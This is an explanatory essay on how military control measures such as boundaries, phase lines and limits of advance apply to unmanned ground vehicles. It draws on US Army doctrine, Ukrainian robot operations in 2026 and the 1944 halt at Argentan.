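# Phase lines, boundaries and limits of advance as bounds on autonomous ground vehicles

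## What maneuver control measures are, and the ground robots they might govern

A maneuver control measure is a line, area or point in a military order that regulates where and when units move. Staff officers draw these measures on a map issued with the written order. The lines include the boundary, which divides ground between neighboring units; the phase line, which gives units a common mark for reporting and timing their progress; and the limit of advance, past which an attacking unit may not send any of its elements. Armies developed these measures for people, who can see that a ford is flooded, check the map and use the radio. Armies now also send thousands of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), which have no crew aboard, across the same ground. Whether a UGV stays on the right side of a line depends a good deal on whether a person or software is driving it.

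### Orders, overlays and neighbors

An order is a document or spoken briefing in which a commander gives subordinates a task, describes the situation, states the mission and explains how the force will carry it out. The control measures that accompany the order make up the overlay, named after the transparent sheet that officers laid over a paper map. The US Army's field manual on tactics, *FM 3-90* (2023), applies the same measures to hand-drawn sheets and digital displays.

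Armies are organized in layers, called echelons. A few platoons of thirty or forty soldiers make up a company, a few companies make up a battalion, and above the battalion come the brigade, the division and the corps. Each headquarters divides its ground among the units below it. Under *FM 3-90*, a unit copies the measures of higher headquarters into its own order, adds its own, and shares the additions with the units above, below and beside it. A platoon leader's map can therefore show lines drawn by several headquarters. The headquarters that drew a line is called its establishing headquarters and has the authority to change it.

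An example shows why units need maneuver control measures. Suppose B Company has to capture a farm three kilometers to its east. A Company is attacking on its left and C Company on its right, and mist and smoke have cut visibility to a couple of hundred meters. B Company's left-hand platoon reaches a bog that isn't on the map, turns north around a wood to avoid it, and comes out directly in front of A Company. A Company's gunners expected no friendly vehicles there and have a few seconds to work out whose they are. Nobody is watching the ground the platoon left, so an enemy squad on the far side of the bog has a clear shot into B Company's flank.

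With control measures in place, a boundary runs along the southern edge of the wood, so both companies know that the wood belongs to A Company, B Company's adjacent unit on that side. A road that crosses the path of all three companies serves as a phase line, and when C Company is late to report crossing it, the battalion commander learns that C Company has fallen behind. A canal beyond the farm serves as the limit of advance, because friendly artillery is about to shell the far bank. The platoon leader still has to deal with the bog, but now knows to call A Company before going north, and A Company's gunners hold their fire because they got the call.

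If a UGV carrying ammunition replaces one of the platoon's vehicles, it faces the same bog, and a person or machine still has to notice that the way around the bog crosses a boundary.

The purposes that *FM 3-90* lists for control measures fit the example closely: assigning responsibilities, coordinating the different parts of the force, controlling operations, and preventing fratricide, which is the killing of soldiers by their own side. But every line also rules out some routes, such as the way around a bog, so US Army doctrine has long favored the fewest control measures that will do the job, to preserve subordinates' flexibility. Boundaries mark the edges of an assigned area, the ground for which a unit is responsible. Under the manual's rule, a unit may maneuver inside its area within the overall plan without close coordination with its neighbors, unless further restricted, which saves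 many radio calls.

### Commander's intent

Commanders know that plans can fail, so an order also states the commander's intent, which is the purpose of the operation and the end the commander wants. This intent guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation.

Suppose B Company's commander wants a farm because enemy gunners there can hit a bridge that the brigade will need tomorrow. The lead platoon reaches the farm and finds it empty. The gunners are in an orchard 400 meters to the north. A platoon leader who understands the commander's intent will turn toward the orchard, as the commander would want if it is on B Company's ground. If it is on A Company's ground, following the intent would mean crossing the boundary. Commanders state an intent so that subordinates can depart from the plan, but they draw lines so that neighboring units can rely on certain parts of the plan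 not changing. Officers usually settle the conflict by talking to each other. Driving software would have the boundary as a list of coordinates and the intent, if at all, as a sentence of text.

UGVs have already somewhat changed who applies a commander's intent, at least in one Ukrainian formation. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) reports that Third Army Corps officers say the vehicles cut paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out that intent. The officers also say the vehicles give the battle captain, who runs current operations in a command post, a shared live picture from which to coordinate units directly, without waiting for approvals to pass through the hierarchy. This is the officers' own assessment, unsupported by measurement. In their account, officers make all the judgments, both interpreting the intent and deciding where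 the vehicles go.

### Rules for movement and rules for fire

The Army's *FM 3-90* lists maneuver control measures separately from fire support coordination measures, which mainly concern artillery and other supporting fire. Measures for direct fire, meaning fire at targets that the gunner can see, come under the maneuver heading, presumably because the units that move also do that shooting. A tank crew may sometimes fire across a line that it has no permission to drive across. For example, a unit may use direct fire across a boundary without asking, provided that it has clearly identified the target as enemy and endangers no friendly forces. It may use indirect fire across the boundary after coordinating with the adjacent unit.

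Movement and fire control measures have to be coordinated when friendly forces converge. For a linkup, in which two separated forces join, the headquarters directs their movement to a linkup point that both can easily recognize. When necessary, it also sets a restricted fire line between them to control where they fire. If the moving force is slower than planned, the headquarters can shift the linkup point toward it, but must then adjust the fire measures too. A vehicle that violates a movement line may therefore end up where friendly gunners have good reason to think there are no friendly forces. This applies to an unarmed supply UGV as much as to a tank, although the UGV has no crew to lose.

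### Who does the driving

In remote driving, a person watches video from the vehicle's cameras and steers the vehicle with a controller. The radio link has to carry video one way and commands the other, continuously and with little delay. If the video freezes for two seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 kilometers an hour travels about 5.5 meters from where the operator last saw it.

Waypoint following depends less on the link. The operator loads a list of map coordinates, and the vehicle steers from each to the next using satellite navigation or another positioning method. The operator needs the link to send the route and to watch or stop the vehicle, but the vehicle can keep going through a gap in coverage. A simple waypoint follower cannot find its way around obstacles such as a fallen tree.

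In self-directed driving, software builds a model of the ground from cameras and other sensors, then picks the path and speed. A UGV that does this within its orders, without a remote driver, is an autonomous vehicle in the strict sense. It could in principle complete a whole trip without communicating. It still needs a communications link to send reports and receive new orders, including notice that a headquarters has moved a line. If the link is lost, the vehicle has only the overlay it had when contact broke.

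Links are harder to maintain on the ground than in the air because hills and vegetation obstruct the signal. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, credits much of the recent growth in Ukrainian UGV operations to Starlink satellite internet terminals, which let operators stay connected far longer than ordinary radio does. Ordinary radio is also easy to jam. Starlink blocked Russian military use of its terminals in February 2026, which gave Ukraine an edge. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink is not immune to jamming either, and that Russia is working with China on ways to block it.

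### UGVs in Ukraine in late 2026

Ukraine's Defense Ministry counted 7,511 UGV missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the monthly series in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reported a record 31,398 in October, or about a thousand a day. Missions have increased because small Russian first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by video into the target, have made the zone near the front too deadly for ordinary trucks to do the supply runs and evacuations they did earlier in the war.

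These figures need some care because they come from a points system in which units log successful missions to earn credit toward new equipment. Units therefore have a reason to log everything they can, while failed trips apparently go uncounted. It is also unclear how much fighting the total includes. Укрінформ's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), from Ukraine's national news agency, describes all 31,398 as logistics and evacuation missions. Farrell writes only that the count includes such missions, and he says UGVs also carry out strikes, reconnaissance and minelaying.

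Either way, combat is a small part of the work. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of UGVs, about 95 percent of tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko. A supply UGV sets out from the rear and stops at a friendly position, so it will seldom come near a limit of advance. It may well pass through the assigned areas of several units, so the control measure it crosses most often is probably a boundary.

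The trips can be long and dangerous. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a UGV drove about 12 kilometers each way, over 12 hours, to fetch a wounded soldier along a route that commanders judged too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle. An FPV drone hit the UGV and its operators briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier survived. In another case in Bidochko's article, a soldier had been stuck for 33 days with Russian forces close by. Six UGVs were lost trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him out after a 64-kilometer journey.

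Russia also uses and loses UGVs. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports the claim in its title alongside the Ukrainian General Staff's count of 3,213 for the entire period since 2022. Some of the gap may exist because one figure counts hits and the other counts losses. Both figures are Ukrainian, and neither is a good basis for an estimate more precise than "thousands."

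### The assault near Lyman

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 armed UGVs of Ukraine's Third Army Corps had attacked Russian positions near Lyman, in Donetsk region. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays their breakdown. Two vehicles carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and the other eight were packed with explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. No Ukrainian infantry took part.

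The attack seems to have failed. In the Russian version, which 24 Канал's *Тривожний дзвіночок* (2026) summarizes for Ukrainian readers, reconnaissance spotted the group, and FPV drones and bomb-dropping drones then beat it back. The military journalist David Axe accepts that the Russian drones won this time, according to the summary of his *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026). There is video of the fighting, but the reported number of vehicles, their weapons and the outcome all come from the Russian side. Neither Defense Express nor 24 Канал quotes the Third Army Corps on the assault. Russian channels might play down a Ukrainian success, but they had less reason to invent an attack that they themselves called alarming.

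A second article from the same broadcaster, 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), attributes the absence of Ukrainian casualties to remote control of the vehicles. It names Russian jamming as the main obstacle to larger attacks of this kind and proposes fiber-optic cable or some onboard AI as the remedy. The concern about jamming suggests that the vehicles were not driving themselves. Defense Express also describes the weapon carriers as remotely operated.

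The headline of that second 24 Канал article calls the attack the first in history by robots alone, which is doubtful. Bidochko notes that the National Guard's Khartiia formation carried out a fully robotic operation with ground drones in late 2024. The Third Army Corps had also sent UGVs with grenade launchers against Russian positions that September, according to РБК-Україна's *Роботи з гранатометами пішли на штурм*. The attack near Lyman was new in the size of its force. The September attacks were part of Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the same district. The robots there cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers in armored trucks still had to ride in and hold the ground, as Axe (2026) reported in *Armored assaults aren't dead*.

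### How much the vehicles drive themselves

On November 29, 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* announced what it called the first reported autonomous combat mission by a UGV. The vehicle covered nearly 20 kilometers without human intervention. The account comes from the Lava regiment of the Khartiia corps, which ran the mission and posted a video. If this was the first such mission, people drove the UGVs on practically all of the 31,398 missions of the month before.

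"Autonomous" here meant that the vehicle followed a predetermined route, using its cameras and other sensors to recognize the terrain and detect obstacles. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand with a laser sensor and built a three-dimensional model of the terrain. This is well beyond simple waypoint following, and it should keep a vehicle moving when the link drops. But the people who planned the route had already accounted for any boundary along it, so the software needed no information about boundaries.

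Ukrainian reporting also uses "autonomous" loosely elsewhere. 24 Канал describes the Third Army Corps' "Griffon" tactic, in which large drones drop UGVs more than ten kilometers behind Russian lines and the vehicles then begin an "autonomous" advance to their targets. The article does not explain who or what picks the path, and the phrase may mean only that the vehicles travel unaccompanied. Choosing a path across a battlefield remains hard. Noone reports that even drones with the latest machine vision struggle on the churned-up ground between the armies, although Tollast expects the Ukrainians to solve the problem at scale.

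American and European programs have aimed more directly at vehicles that find their own way. In 2022 RACER, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, began field tests of software that drives off-road at speed. In 2025 the US Army halted its Robotic Combat Vehicle, a purpose-built armed UGV, and hired three companies, Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI, to fit self-driving software to a light troop carrier it already owned. In Europe the Estonian firm Milrem Robotics led iMUGS, an EU-funded project to develop a standard UGV with autonomous functions for several armies. All of this was development and testing rather than use in combat.

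For now, if anyone keeps a vehicle within these lines, it is the operator. An operator with the overlay on a second screen can stop at a boundary and call the adjacent unit, much as the platoon leader at the bog would. But a remotely driven vehicle need not have anything that prevents an operator without the overlay from driving across. On a pre-scanned route, the planner is responsible instead, and can check every meter against the overlay before the vehicle leaves but cannot foresee the bog. The driving software itself needs the boundary, in a form it can compute with, only when the vehicle picks its own way around the bog.

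## Boundaries: who owns which ground

A different commander is responsible for the ground on each side of a boundary. Soldiers say that the commander's unit owns that ground, and a unit can own a hill without having any soldiers on it. A Company owned the wood beside the bog in this sense.

### Forward, lateral and rear boundaries

*FM 3-90* names each boundary by its position relative to the unit and the enemy. Lateral boundaries are the left and right limits of a unit's assigned area. The rear boundary is the limit on the side away from the enemy, and the rear area of the next headquarters up begins behind it. The forward boundary is the farthest limit of the unit's responsibility toward the enemy. It often lies well ahead of the leading soldiers, because a commander may have to find and shell enemy forces on ground that nobody has taken yet. The forward boundary also limits movement, but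 armies use a separate line, the limit of advance, to stop an attack.

Staff officers normally draw boundaries along features that soldiers can recognize on the ground. Under the manual's rule, though, a boundary should not split responsibility for key terrain (ground that gives a marked advantage to whichever side holds it) or for a road, river or railway. A boundary can still follow a road or river, the easiest features to recognize, if it runs along one edge so that the whole feature goes to one unit. The boundary in the bog example follows the southern edge of the wood for this reason.

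The manual gives no reasons for the rule, but they are easy to see. If a boundary ran down the middle of a road, two companies could both send trucks along it, and neither would have the authority to decide whose column went first or to close the road to clear mines. If the boundary ran over the top of a hill, A Company could clear its half and stop, while enemy soldiers on B Company's half went on shooting.

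*The Argentan-Falaise Pocket*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the Second World War, describes a dispute over a road between two American units in Normandy on August 13, 1944. The 318th Infantry Regiment's orders took it straight across the routes of the 90th Division, which belonged to a different corps. The 90th ordered the regiment off the road, but the regiment refused because its own orders were clear. The 90th's corps sent an officer to tell it to "get the hell off the road." The regiment answered that it took orders from someone else and sent a light plane to its division headquarters for help. That evening its division commander told it to clear the road and camp where it was, but the campsite was also in the 90th's way.

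Both units were following their orders. The written order from the regiment's corps omitted an instruction to stop on meeting the neighboring corps, and the mission was already unnecessary by the time the argument began.

### What comes with the ground

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) lists the duties that go with an area of operations, the most complete kind of assigned area. The area's commander decides which units may set up where and controls traffic on its roads. The commander must also secure the area, gather information about it, recover people stranded in it, and clear fires, which means checking that nobody friendly is in the way before another unit shoots into it. Duties to civilians include providing basic security, food, water and shelter. A higher commander can add to or shorten this list and keeps responsibility for any ground not assigned to a subordinate, so in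 principle someone is responsible for all the ground inside the outermost boundary.

Some shapes on an overlay look like assigned areas but do not give a unit ownership of the ground. For example, artillery units do not own a position area for artillery, which covers several square kilometers where they can move their guns between firing positions. Under *FM 3-90*, other units can drive through without the gunners' clearance, though they should try to contact them first, partly because enemy artillery may be firing back at the guns. A driver could not tell from the shape of an outline on a screen whether to call before entering.

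### Asking the neighbor

*FM 3-90* sets out when a unit may shoot across a boundary, but it does not explicitly say when a unit may drive across one. It implies that crossing requires coordination, since a unit is free to move without close coordination only inside its own area. B Company can go through A Company's wood if the two companies arrange it.

A contact point is an easily identifiable place where two or more units have to meet at a date and time that a commander sets in advance, so they don't have to rely on chance radio calls to coordinate. Commanders often put one where a phase line crosses a lateral boundary. In the farm attack, that would be where the road meets the edge of A Company's ground. If both units are moving, or both are stationary, the commander above them normally picks the place and time. If only one is moving, the commander of the stationary unit normally picks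 them and tells the other. A coordination point serves much the same purpose but has no fixed time. Planners also use one where a boundary crosses the forward edge of a defended area, because the neighboring units there have to agree on who covers what.

These meetings matter because each neighbor may assume that the other is watching the boundary, which makes it a weak spot. On August 15, 1944, an Allied attack along the boundary between two German corps broke through the defenses and reached the river Dives, according to *The Argentan-Falaise Pocket*. *FM 3-90* suggests placing reserves well forward at first, partly to hide from the enemy where the boundaries run. Two leaders meet at a contact point to compare what they know and settle what each will do next. A UGV could easily drive there on time, but arriving would not by itself accomplish this.

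### Areas of operations and zones

An area of operations has boundaries all the way around. A zone, which headquarters assign to attacking units, has lateral and rear boundaries but no forward boundary. (Defenders have an equivalent, the sector.) The U.S. Army manual recommends zones for fast attacks in which the front keeps moving, because the higher headquarters can adjust its long-range operations ahead of the unit without redrawing any boundary. It can also add a limit of advance if it wants the unit to stop somewhere. The unit has all the duties of an area of operations behind its leading troops, so the ground it fully owns grows as it advances.

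*Not Just Arbitrary Lines* (Schoffer and Maness, 2025), by two staff officers of the US 1st Armored Division, describes how the division tried both. At the National Training Center in January 2024, it used zones and sectors. Its brigades had no forward boundary, so it used a coordinated fire line to mark where their fight ended and the division's began. Artillery can engage targets beyond such a line with less prior coordination, which speeds up the shooting but doesn't make anyone responsible for the targets. A few months later, while training for a large exercise called Warfighter 25-1, the division switched entirely to areas of operations and gave each brigade a forward boundary.

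The extra boundaries created more work. The corps set the division's forward boundary, which soon lay farther out than the division could deal with, so the division had to ask for changes or arrange special permission to strike there. Its rear area kept growing as it advanced, and it could not hand this ground over without asking the corps, which was also short of troops to secure it. The planners had assumed the division would meet the enemy deep inside its area, but the enemy reached the first river crossing before the division did. The boundaries did not suit the fight that followed, and the division lost 48 hours and a good deal of its strength. Schoffer and Maness recommend agreeing in advance on the conditions that will trigger each boundary shift.

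The division's experience shows the trade-off of a forward boundary fairly well. The boundary settles who owns the ground ahead, but somebody then has to keep moving it. The experience doesn't show that areas of operations work better, because it comes from one division in training, which switched in order to follow doctrine on what a fire line is for.

### The halt at Argentan

The best-known argument about a boundary concerns Normandy in August 1944. General Omar Bradley commanded the American 12th Army Group. General Bernard Montgomery commanded the British and Canadian 21 Army Group and, until September, also directed all Allied ground forces, including Bradley's. General Dwight Eisenhower commanded them both. On August 6 Montgomery set the boundary between the two army groups a few miles south of the town of Argentan, as the official historian Forrest Pogue records in *The Breakout and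 Pursuit to the Seine*.

The next day the Germans attacked westward, sending most of two armies, more than 100,000 men, deeper into a pocket. Bradley proposed to trap them, and Montgomery agreed. The Canadians would come south through Falaise to Argentan, and the American XV Corps would come north as far as the boundary. Montgomery thought the Canadians would get there first, because they had less ground to cover and he expected the Germans to mass against the Americans.

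He was wrong about that. The Canadians stalled about 13 kilometers short of Falaise, while XV Corps advanced quickly from the south. Its commander, General Wade Haislip, reported on August 12 that he was about to take his last objective. Just after midnight his superior, General George Patton, told him to push on slowly toward Falaise, which lay well beyond the boundary. That afternoon Bradley halted XV Corps just south of Argentan, already slightly over the boundary and nearly 40 kilometers from the Canadians.

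The Allies did not seal the pocket until August 20. Army historian Blumenson's *General Bradley's Decision at Argentan (13 August 1944)* gives estimates that 20,000 to 40,000 Germans escaped. The Allies took 50,000 prisoners in the area and found 10,000 dead.

### Why Bradley stopped

Bradley gave more than one explanation for stopping XV Corps. He said he lacked the authority to send it farther because the ground beyond the boundary was Montgomery's. He also wrote in his memoir, in a passage that *The Breakout and Pursuit to the Seine* quotes, "The decision to stop Patton was mine alone." Elsewhere in the memoir he blamed Montgomery for the gap.

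There were good reasons to stop that had nothing to do with who owned the ground:

- German resistance had stiffened that morning, and XV Corps might not have got through Argentan at all.
- The corps had a hole of about 40 kilometers on its left, and the Germans were preparing to attack through it. American intelligence apparently didn't know about the plan, but the hole was plain enough.
- The Canadians were due to attack again the next day and might have closed the gap themselves.
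- Bradley believed, wrongly, that most of the Germans were already fleeing east. He feared that they would trample a thin line of American troops.
- Bringing the two forces together would have restricted Allied artillery and aircraft, which were doing great damage inside the pocket.

Other explanations are weaker. Bradley later called a head-on meeting with the Canadians dangerous and uncontrollable, but he also suggested choosing a conspicuous landmark as the meeting place or shifting one of the advances a few miles sideways to reduce the danger. A rumor held that Allied time bombs on the roads had forced the halt, but the bombs had fuses of at most twelve hours, so they could not have endangered the Americans.

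How much the boundary mattered is harder to judge, and Blumenson seems to have changed his view. His essay justifies the halt with four tactical considerations and does not list the lack of authority among them. *The Argentan-Falaise Pocket*, from his later volume in the official history, gives five probable reasons, the first being that Montgomery had not moved the boundary and so appeared not to want the Americans any farther north.

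The boundary probably mattered more on August 14 than on August 13. By then another American corps was closing the hole on XV Corps' left, so XV Corps could have attacked north more safely. Montgomery had had a day to invite the Americans across the boundary but hadn't. Bradley, without consulting him, sent part of XV Corps east toward the Seine instead.

### Who could have moved the line

Montgomery could have moved the boundary at any time, because he had drawn it and commanded the forces on both sides. The Canadian historian Copp (2017), in *The havoc continues closing in on Falaise*, faults him for leaving it in place and giving Argentan to tired, understrength Canadian divisions while the Americans were advancing easily. Montgomery's chief of staff, Francis de Guingand, also thought the Allies might have closed the gap if the boundary had not held the Americans back. Eisenhower could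 have overruled Montgomery, but he preferred not to interfere in tactical decisions and backed Bradley's choice to keep to the boundary.

Bradley could only ask Montgomery for permission, and it isn't certain whether he did. According to a note to *The Argentan-Falaise Pocket*, his operations officer recalled that Bradley telephoned Montgomery and was refused, but Bradley denied ever asking. The chapter itself accepts his denial and offers a reason for his silence. In a coalition, a proposal from Bradley would have amounted to a recommendation, and Montgomery would have felt pressed to accept a risk that Bradley would not wholeheartedly recommend.

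Montgomery readily agreed when General Courtney Hodges, whose First Army was farther west along the same boundary, asked on August 15 to continue north of it. Two days later, Bradley moved the boundary between Hodges's army and Patton's to give Hodges the villages where the pocket would finally close, as *Closing the Pocket* describes. Bradley commanded both armies, so he needed nobody's consent.

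Still, a request on August 13 might not have trapped the Germans. Blumenson thinks XV Corps could probably have taken Argentan but doubts it could have held a closed ring for long.

Crossing a line without asking had already done harm at Argentan. On August 12 Haislip told the French 2d Armored Division to pass west of a forest south of the town. Its commander split it into three columns, one of which went east of the forest on a road Haislip had reserved for an American armored division. That column blocked the American division's advance for six hours. The Germans used the time to organize the defense that stopped the Americans when they attacked.

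### What a keep-in polygon leaves out

The obvious way to give an autonomous vehicle a boundary is a keep-in polygon, a closed shape on a digital map that the vehicle has to stay inside. For an area of operations, the polygon can match the boundaries exactly. A zone has no front edge, so someone has to draw one to close the polygon.

If XV Corps had been a column of autonomous vehicles with such a polygon, it would have stopped more or less where it did. On August 13 it had an open flank and good reason to wait. On August 15 Montgomery was prepared to let American troops through, but the vehicles would still have stopped there because the polygon's coordinates would not have changed.

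A polygon shows only whether a position is inside or outside, and not who is responsible for the ground. Software that has only the polygon cannot distinguish A Company's wood from a minefield or the canal bank that friendly artillery is about to shell, because all three are outside. But A Company owns the wood and can say whether it is safe to enter and whether anyone else is using it. Staying inside the polygon also does not guarantee that a vehicle will keep out of another unit's way. The 318th Infantry was on the route in its orders when it blocked the 90th Division.

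Responsibility for ground also determines who needs to know what the vehicle finds there. If a supply UGV's cameras pick up a collapsed culvert on B Company's ground, B Company has to close the road or repair it. If the culvert is 50 meters farther north, A Company has to do so, and a report sent only to B Company may not reach A Company before its next truck reaches the culvert. A staff officer can use the boundary to decide where to send the report, but not a bare polygon, which contains no information about A Company.

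The polygon also leaves out the neighbor's power to consent. A Company's commander can let one UGV through the wood for the next 20 minutes without moving the boundary. The power to move the boundary belongs to the battalion that drew it. Montgomery had both powers at Argentan, which makes them easy to confuse. Software could represent consent as a temporary addition to the polygon, covering one piece of ground for one vehicle and a limited time. Each edge of the polygon would have to carry the name of the unit on the other side, so that the software could record whose consent it was.

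A person with access to the software could skip all that and enlarge the polygon, perhaps in a few seconds. The vehicle would then find its way around the bog and remain inside its polygon, but it would be directly in front of A Company's gunners, who would have heard nothing about it.

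## Phase lines: reports and triggers rather than barriers

The road in the farm attack is a phase line, so B Company's vehicles should drive across it without stopping, and the battalion commander only wants a report that they have crossed. A supply UGV that treated every line on its overlay as the edge of a keep-in polygon would stop at the road.

### Report and keep going

The US Army's tactics manual defines a phase line as an easily identified feature that a force uses to control and coordinate its operations. Where they can, commanders put phase lines on roads, railway tracks, rivers and ridgelines, so that a driver can tell in the dark when the vehicle has reached one. Each line has a name, such as Phase Line Amber, for use in orders and on the radio.

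Under the manual, units normally report crossing a phase line but do not halt there unless specifically directed to. A programmer could easily mistake a phase line for a barrier, because geofencing software usually uses lines to stop vehicles.

The programmer could also mistake the phase line for a boundary. A phase line isn't a boundary and doesn't divide responsibility between units unless the order specifies otherwise. In the farm attack, B Company owns the ground on both sides of its stretch of the road, Phase Line Amber. Software that treated the road as a boundary might hold a UGV there while requesting consent from a nonexistent neighboring unit, and might also send reports about the far side to the wrong unit.

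A single phase line can have several functions. In the manual's drawing of a sample attack, Phase Line Robert marks both where the unit changes formation and where supporting fire has to shift. Under the U.S. Army's *Military Symbols*, a phase line with a special purpose should be labeled with that purpose at both ends. Control measure symbols can also show start and end times, or "O/O" for "on order." But the instruction to halt may appear only in the written order or come later by radio, so a vehicle that loads the lines without the text could miss it.

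The crossing report needs little more than who crossed, which line and when. It normally covers a unit, whose vehicles don't all cross at once. If four UGVs travel 100 meters apart at 6 kilometers an hour, the last one crosses Amber three minutes after the first. The order has to specify whether the group has crossed when the first vehicle is over or when the last one is, and whether headquarters wants one report or four.

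British officers sometimes call phase lines "report lines". Stack (2014), in *The Commander's Toolbox*, argues that automatic tracking has made some of this control unnecessary, because a headquarters that can see its units on a screen needs to intervene only when something goes wrong. A UGV that transmits its position every few seconds has in effect already reported. However, the enemy can jam the tracking signal, so Stack would still draw a full set of control measures before the operation starts.

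### Lines that trigger something more

An attack begins at the line of departure. Companies cross this line at a set time, normally called H-hour, so that they reach the enemy in the order and at the times the battalion planned. A unit that has to wait stays in an attack position, a covered spot on the friendly side of the line, for as short a time as possible because parked vehicles make a good target. Headquarters sometimes use H-hour for the start of another phase, such as an airborne landing, so software can't treat it as always meaning the time to cross the line of departure.

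Farther on, at the probable line of deployment, the unit spreads out from its traveling formation into its assault formation. Planners try to put this line beyond the range of effective enemy direct fire. A vehicle that changes formation late may have to do it under enemy fire.

The final coordination line lies close to the enemy position. Artillery and mortars shelling that position have to stop or switch to other targets as friendly vehicles close in. The commander makes the last adjustments to this fire before the unit crosses the line, so a vehicle that crosses on its own schedule may drive into its own side's shells. Stack describes a British barrage for Operation Bluecoat in Normandy in July 1944 that moved forward 100 yards every four minutes, or about 1.4 kilometers an hour. A UGV that started 200 meters behind that barrage at 6 kilometers an hour would have caught up with it in under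 three minutes.

When one force passes through another's positions, the battle handover line marks where responsibility for the fight shifts between them. In an attack, the stationary force is responsible for the ground up to the line and the passing force for the ground beyond it. The stationary force's direct-fire weapons can support the passing force until the passage is complete. A UGV that crosses with the passing force would need to change which headquarters it asks for permission and which it reports to.

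River crossings use a similar measure called a release line, where a different headquarters takes control of movement. The name can mislead programmers, because the U.S. Army definition does not require a vehicle to wait there for release.

A staff officer could write each of these lines as an event rule with a trigger, an action, a report and an instruction on waiting. The tactics manual supplies the triggers and most of the actions. It covers reports and waiting in much less detail, so the last two columns of the table are an interpretation, which an order could override.

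| Line | Condition | Action | Report | Wait for release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phase line | Vehicle crosses | Continue | Unit, line and time | No, unless the order directs a halt |
| Line of departure | H-hour arrives | Cross and begin the attack | Time of crossing | Yes, until H-hour or an order to go |
| Probable line of deployment | Vehicle arrives | Move into assault formation | In formation | Usually no |
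| Final coordination line | Vehicle arrives | Begin the final approach once supporting fire has moved | Ready to cross | Yes, until someone confirms that the fire has moved |
| Battle handover line | Vehicle crosses with the passing force | Switch to the headquarters now responsible | Crossing, to both headquarters | Only if the two forces have not finished arranging the handover |
| Disengagement line | Enemy crosses and meets the set criteria | Leave for the next position | Enemy crossing and own departure | Depends on the order |

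### When the enemy crosses the line

The enemy's position triggers the disengagement line in the last row. Defenders who want to slow an attacker without getting trapped in a fight draw this line across the ground in front of them. When the enemy crosses it, the defenders move back to their next position.

To follow this rule, a vehicle needs to detect and identify what crosses the line, or receive a message from someone who can, in addition to tracking its own position. Identification matters because friendly scouts may come back over the same line. If any vehicle could trigger the rule, their return could cause the UGVs to abandon the position.

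Crossing the line may not be enough to trigger disengagement, because the commander can set further criteria, such as a number of enemy vehicles of a certain type, a level of friendly losses or an enemy move around the flank. The commander can also draw a separate disengagement line for each weapon system, so two UGVs side by side with different weapons might have to leave at different times.

A delay line looks much like a disengagement line but can require the opposite action. The U.S. Army symbols manual defines a delay line as one that the enemy is not allowed to cross before a certain time or condition. Suppose the set time is 09:00 and enemy tanks reach the line at 08:40. At a disengagement line, the defenders should leave once the tanks are across, but at a delay line they have to keep the tanks from crossing for another 20 minutes. A UGV's camera would show the same tanks in the same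 place in both cases.

Under the Army's tactics manual, commanders should not commit their reserve just because the enemy has reached a certain phase line. Artillery and the units already defending may be able to deal with the attack, leaving the reserve available for a more serious threat. An autonomous vehicle in the reserve should therefore report the crossing and stay where it is until the commander decides whether to commit the reserve.

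### Two vehicles and a platoon at Phase Line Amber

Suppose B Company sends two autonomous vehicles and a platoon toward the farm. One vehicle is a scout with cameras. The other can clear a lane through a strip of mines just short of the farm in five minutes. The platoon's crewed vehicles move at walking pace because infantry are walking beside them. They all leave the line of departure at 06:00. Phase Line Amber is 2 kilometers ahead, and the mines are 1 kilometer beyond it.

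| | Speed | Reaches Amber | Reaches the mines without stopping | Reaches the mines if released from Amber at 06:35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout vehicle | 12 km/h | 06:10 | 06:15 | 06:40 |
| Mine-clearing vehicle | 6 km/h | 06:20 | 06:30 | 06:45 |
| Platoon | 4 km/h | 06:30 | 06:45 | 06:50 |

In one version of the plan, the company commander wants a quiet approach through the mist and intends the vehicles to "report and continue" at Amber. The mine-clearing vehicle should open its lane by 06:35, ten minutes before the platoon arrives. But somebody has set the vehicles to "hold until released," so they stop at Amber at 06:10 and 06:20 and report their arrival. Nobody releases them, because nobody knows they are waiting. The platoon crosses the road 400 meters to the south and can't see them.

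At 06:45 the platoon reaches the mines and finds no lane. If the platoon leader works out the problem at once and gets a release message through, the mine-clearing vehicle arrives at 06:55 and finishes at 07:00. By then the platoon has spent 15 minutes in front of a minefield, within range of the farm, while the scout vehicle has been sitting beside a road since 06:10.

In another version, friendly mortars will shell the farm and the mines until 06:35, and the commander means "hold until released." Everyone should wait at Amber until the shelling stops. The lane would then open at 06:50, just as the platoon reached it. But this time somebody has set the vehicles to "report and continue." The scout reaches the mines at 06:15 and the mine-clearing vehicle at 06:30, both before the shelling ends. Either the mortars hit them, or the mortar crews stop early to spare them and give the defenders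 time to recover. If the mortars destroy the mine-clearing vehicle, the platoon has no way through the mines.

Neither setting is a safe default. In the first version, the vehicle put people in danger by stopping, which is what engineers often make a machine do when in doubt. A fixed time, such as "hold until 06:35," would avoid the need for a release message, but the vehicles would then leave at 06:35 even if the mortars were running late.

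The crossing report, "At Amber, 06:20", could have come from a vehicle that was waiting or from one that was driving on. Adding the word "continuing" would have exposed both mistakes and given the commander ten minutes to stop the mine-clearing vehicle before it reached the shelling.

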